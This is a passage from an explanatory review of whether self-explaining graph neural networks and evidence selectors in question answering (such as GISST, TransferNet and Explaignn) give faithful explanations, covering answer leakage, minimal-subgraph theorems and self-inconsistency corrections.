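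The designs differ in how easily the part that selects the explanation can find the answer itself and pass it on through its selection. In TransferNet's version for knowledge graphs, the question encoder chooses relations without seeing the graph, so it cannot look up the answer there and then choose a path to it. In Explaignn, the answering network was trained on full graphs and not on the selector's output, so the two could not develop an arbitrary code. But the selector learned to prefer snippets connected to the correct answer, which means it learned to predict the answer. If 15 of the 20 remaining snippets mentioned Tom Hanks, the answering network could do well by choosing the most frequent name.

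*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proposes to prevent leakage by choosing features without giving the selector access to the full set. A system that has access only to the edges leaving its current entity is similar, but vectors learned from the whole graph can give it some of the information it is not supposed to have.

### Self-explaining networks outside question answering

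The most direct tests of this design are on *self-explaining* graph networks, which present part of their own computation as the explanation. Many select a subgraph and classify the whole graph from it. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested several of these networks on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs, comparing each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size.

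One of the networks, GISST, learns to keep its selected subgraph small, which makes it the most similar to Explaignn. In the table, "change" measures how much the predicted probabilities shift when the network receives only the subgraph, so lower is better. "Necessity" measures how often removing the subgraph changes whether the prediction is correct, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Change, GISST's explanation | Change, random subgraph | Necessity, GISST's explanation | Necessity, random subgraph |
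|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules (BBBP) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| House or ring | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Combinations of shapes | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Only the third dataset shows a large advantage in either measure, and even there random subgraphs were just as necessary. Results also varied considerably between training runs. Another network, which compares graphs with learned examples, classified every graph in the third dataset correctly. But removing its explanation changed whether the answer was correct in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for removing a random subgraph. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that it is "hard to assert that self-explainable GNNs are faithful by design". They call the results preliminary, and some of the changes may come from giving a network unfamiliar graphs.

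Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, give a theoretical reason for such results. They prove that when a network is perfectly accurate and either keeps or drops each edge, several popular training methods favour the smallest subgraph that still produces the right label. They also prove that such a minimal explanation can be completely unfaithful if faithfulness requires both sufficiency and necessity.

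The proof uses the task of deciding whether a graph contains an edge. In a triangle, the smallest explanation for "yes" is a single edge. That edge is sufficient, but removing it leaves two others, so the answer never changes and the necessity score is zero. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the sufficiency and necessity scores, so it is also zero.

A minimal explanation can also fail to show which rule a network uses. Suppose one network checks whether a graph has any edge and another checks whether every node has an edge. Both output "yes" for a triangle, and for both the smallest explanation is a single edge with its two nodes. By analogy, a single film starring John Krasinski would be a minimal explanation both for the claim that a director has worked with him and for the claim that he appears in all of that director's films, because the explanation leaves out the other films.

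Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for tasks that ask only whether some pattern exists, a minimal explanation of a "yes" stays sufficient whatever other parts of the graph are put back. Their *dual-channel* network is meant to limit the graph part to such tasks. A simple, readable rule handles the features of individual nodes, a self-explaining network handles the structure, and the model learns whether to use one or both. It was at least as accurate as ordinary self-explaining networks on three artificial and five real datasets. This design would be difficult to apply to question answering because the part outside the graph is usually a large text encoder, not a readable rule.

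In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain*, Azzolin and colleagues show that many self-explaining networks can reach the lowest possible error while giving explanations unrelated to their choice of label. They also show that most faithfulness measures can fail to detect such explanations.

### Explaining the explanation again

If a selected subgraph contains what the network used, running the network on that subgraph should select the same edges again, but often it does not. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* traces the differences to message passing. The network scores an edge using the vectors of its two nodes. Those vectors depend on messages from neighbouring nodes, and the first selection has weakened some of these messages. On artificial graphs with known shapes, the scores of edges in the shapes were mostly stable, while the scores of some irrelevant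 edges changed.

The paper uses this instability to correct the display. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first run and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\; \left(1 - \eta\,\left|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}\right|\right) m^{(1)}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that drops from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, below a stable edge at 0.7. The corrected explanations agreed better with the known shapes, at 4% to 6% more computation. But the network made its prediction with the original scores. Unless it predicts again with the corrected ones, the new display is more plausible and a less exact record of what the network used.

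### Applying these results to questions

None of these studies of self-explaining networks tested a question answering system that retrieves or reads facts. The theorem about existence tasks should still apply to many path questions, because the answer depends on whether a pattern exists, such as a chain from Rand Paul through a hotel to a river. A single path can then guarantee the answer without being necessary, as the two routes to the Ohio River showed. The guarantee does not extend to questions with "not", "all" or "the smallest", because facts outside the path can change the answer.

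The proof about coded selections should apply whenever the selector reads all the evidence and is trained jointly with the answering network. It shows that such codes can arise but gives no estimate of how often they do. Christiansen and colleagues' comparison with random subgraphs is an empirical result about particular networks, so it may not hold for question answering.

TransferNet's relation scores on a knowledge graph depend only on the question, so self-inconsistency cannot affect them. It could affect Explaignn, which scores each snippet after that snippet has exchanged messages with others. Running Explaignn's selector again on the 20 snippets it selected would show how stable the ranking is. Replacing some of them with irrelevant snippets that also mention Tom Hanks would test whether the last network uses the content of the evidence or only counts how often names appear.
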